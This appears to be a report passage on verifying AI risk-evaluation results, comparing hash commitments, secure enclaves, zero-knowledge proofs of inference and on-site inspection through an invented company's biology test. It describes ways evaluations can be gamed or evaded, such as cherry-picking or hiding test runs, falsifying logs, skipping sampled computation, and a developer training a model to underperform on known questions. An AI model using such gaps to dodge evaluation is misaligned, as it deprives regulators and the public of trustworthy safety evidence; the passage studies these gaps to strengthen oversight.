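Suppose the invented company finishes its biology test on March 3. Its log, L, records 284 correct answers to 400 questions, a score of 71%.

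1. The company picks a long random number, r, and keeps it secret.
2. It joins r to the log, computes c = H(r, L), where H is the hash function, and publishes c.
3. In September the AI Office asks for the log. The company sends L and r in confidence, and officials compute the hash themselves and compare it with c.

If the company had changed 284 to 244 in the meantime, the strings would not match. The random number stops outsiders from guessing what the log contains. If the log contained only the number of correct answers, a rival could hash all 401 possible scores in well under a second and see which one gave the published string.

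The company can also hash each question separately with its own random number and combine the hashes in a tree. It could then show officials 30 of the 400 questions and prove they belonged to the original test without revealing the other 370.

A match proves that the company had this exact log when it published c, but not that the log was accurate or complete. Suppose the company ran the test three times, got 284, 297 and 311 correct answers, and committed only to the first log. The AI Office's check would still succeed. The company could number its entries and include each entry's hash in the next, which would stop it from deleting an entry later, but this wouldn't reveal a run that it never logged.

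Developers sometimes choose which of their results to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the top scorer. A developer testing for dangerous abilities would instead be tempted to publish the lowest score.

### Running the test on secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also carries a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running inside. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets people check what the enclave will do with their data before they send it.

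Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to run hidden questions on a hidden model:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts up, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation. The developer and the auditor each check it.
3. The developer sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read what the other sent.
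4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to that result, and publishes the statement in a public log.

The signed statement proves that a specific model got a specific score on a specific test. Later, a user can send prompts to an enclave that loads only a model whose hash matches the audited model's.

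The prototype worked, but it produced fewer than 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip (GPU), the hardware that normally runs AI models. The enclaves did not support GPUs, so it ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. Their lower figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without an enclave.

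They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the full version, running on a GPU with room for longer prompts, answered 58.9%. On a test for dangerous abilities, a gap like that could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold even though the signature on its score was valid.

Newer chips have removed much of the computing overhead. Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave that included an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The questions came from a reserve set, held by the benchmark group MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. A similar trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2, a five-year-old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it. They found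 that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck. They published no scores, so the pilot shows that the arrangement can work but not how safe the model is.

The code that runs a model can contain trade secrets too. The pilot's design lets each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google could not rewrite all its proprietary code to meet that condition in time, so some of it went unchecked. AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the evaluation, knew this and accepted it.

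Data in an enclave stays secret as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against the enclave's users. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. MLCommons therefore had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests, as Trask and colleagues partly acknowledge.

FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of researchers in the field, adds that enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and that current versions are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. But a developer might reasonably refuse, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak its model.

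### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then runs the model on a prompt and computes a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can verify this without seeing the weights.

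*zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines a similar proof for a test score. The auditor knows the test material and the claimed score, and the proof shows that the committed weights produce that score. The auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

However, the developer sees the test questions because it has to run the model to compute the proof. Unlike an enclave, this kind of proof can't hide an evaluator's private test from the developer.

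For years these proofs were too slow to use on large models. One 2025 preprint reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot check whether a reply came from the model a company claims to be running.

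*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest FlashProve can handle, is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as normal use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

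Two other systems from the same month make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a longer reply but does not hide the weights completely. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks a random sample of the computation and has been tested mostly on small models.

| System | Reported cost | What one proof checks | Suitable for secret weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | By default, one token after up to 1,024 tokens of text | Yes |
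| Sable | 41 to 50 times the time to compute the same tokens | Every token, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens | No, about 20,000 proofs would leak them |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | A random sample of the computation | Yes |

The overhead figures use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. Sampling also leaves room for cheating. At Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation behind every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proving then requires about 6.6 times as much computation.

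FlashProve is already fast enough for some simple tests. If the invented company's 400 questions were multiple-choice and each fitted within 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all the answers in about an hour, and a regulator could check them in less than two. But these proofs would cover only the 48% score. The company reached 71% by giving the model laboratory software and repeated attempts. Those runs would probably exceed the 1,024-token limit, and FlashProve proves only what the model computed, not what the software did.

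Song's more basic objection is that FlashProve proves the behavior of a substitute for the model. The substitute uses whole-number arithmetic, which a proof can handle exactly, in place of the model's usual arithmetic. According to Solberg, the substitute's first choice of next token differed from the original's in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Many of those differences may not matter, but they could change a score that is close to a threshold.

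Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to check the mathematics behind FlashProve. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### Inspection on the developer's premises

A regulator or evaluator can also read the files on the developer's premises, as the Federal Trade Commission already can. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

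Inspection exposes more secrets than an enclave or a proof, because inspectors read the material and remember some of it. It also gives outsiders nothing to check, so they have to trust the inspector. But an inspector can ask why a test failed, read the transcripts and notice that a folder is missing. METR, for example, caught a survey error in Anthropic's February risk report that no proof about a model's weights would have revealed.

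Inspection works better when the developer has already committed to its log. Suppose the invented company had falsified 40 of its 400 entries. An inspector who checked 30 entries at random and could recognize a false one would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The commitment would prevent the company from correcting the log after learning which entries the inspector had chosen.

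A false entry can be hard to recognize. The inspector could ask the model the same question again, but according to the workshop report, models do not always give the same answer twice. Even adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU can change the result. The inspector would therefore have to look for a pattern of differences rather than a single mismatch.

### What each method could protect in the example report

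The invented company's overall conclusion is already public, so it needs no protection. The table covers the other five items in its risk report.

| Item | Commitment | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the biological-risk test | Hidden until the company opens the log | Goes only to agreed recipients | Revealed, with proof that it is correct | Inspector sees it |
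| Method of drawing out ability | Hidden until opened | Hidden, if the evaluator accepts code it can't fully read | Not covered by current systems | Inspector sees it but need not take a copy |
| Held-out test questions | Hidden until opened, and the company can open a few at a time | Hidden from everyone except their owner | Visible to the developer and, in current designs, the checker | Inspector can read a sample |
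| Training compute | Hidden until opened | Not covered by a test of the finished model | Early research only | Inspector can read the records |
| Unresolved safety failure | Hidden until opened | The failure rate can come out without the attack | Can prove single replies, but the checker sees the attack | Inspector sees everything, including the notes on failed fixes |

A main use of enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs in an evaluation is to protect the model's weights, which the risk report does not contain. These tools are more useful to evaluators and the public than to the AI Office, which can demand the full report and even the weights. A cryptographic commitment may be more useful to the AI Office, since it costs almost nothing and makes it harder for a company to alter its log after a request arrives.

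The safeguard failure is well suited to testing in an enclave. An evaluator could load its own split requests, run them against the hidden model and release only the finding that one in five succeeded. The evaluator would not see the weights, and neither the company nor the public would see the requests. However, the company could not use the result to fix the weakness unless the evaluator later told it which requests had worked.

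### What verification leaves open

A signature or proof can be valid even if the test is bad. If 50 of the 400 biology questions had wrong answer keys, an enclave would still sign the score. Someone with the right expertise has to read the questions, or at least a random sample.

These methods also can't establish that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Keeping the test questions secret helps with part of the problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for new security hardware, points out that a developer that can't see the questions can't train its model to do badly on them. But a weak testing setup gives a low score even if nobody cheats.

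Hiding the details can make errors harder to find. METR cut its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 by about half after reviewers read the transcripts. An enclave that released only the overall result would have certified the original estimate.

Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators also currently have no way to confirm that the company tested the same model it offers to customers. FlashProve could help. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists enforcing rules that allow only approved models among the system's possible uses. Because the system can compute proofs after the model has replied, a regulator could demand them for a random sample of requests. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to a company's GPU bill. But this check would not cover the separate filters around a model, or a more capable model that the company used only internally.

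None of these methods would reveal a test that the developer ran elsewhere and never mentioned. Under the hardware proposal, the developer would prove that particular tests took place at regular intervals during training, which would show that it ran the required tests but not that it ran no others. An inspector could compare the log with the developer's computing records, but a run of 400 questions uses so little computing power that it would be easy to miss. Finding it would probably depend on a legal duty to record every test and on employees who felt free to report omissions.
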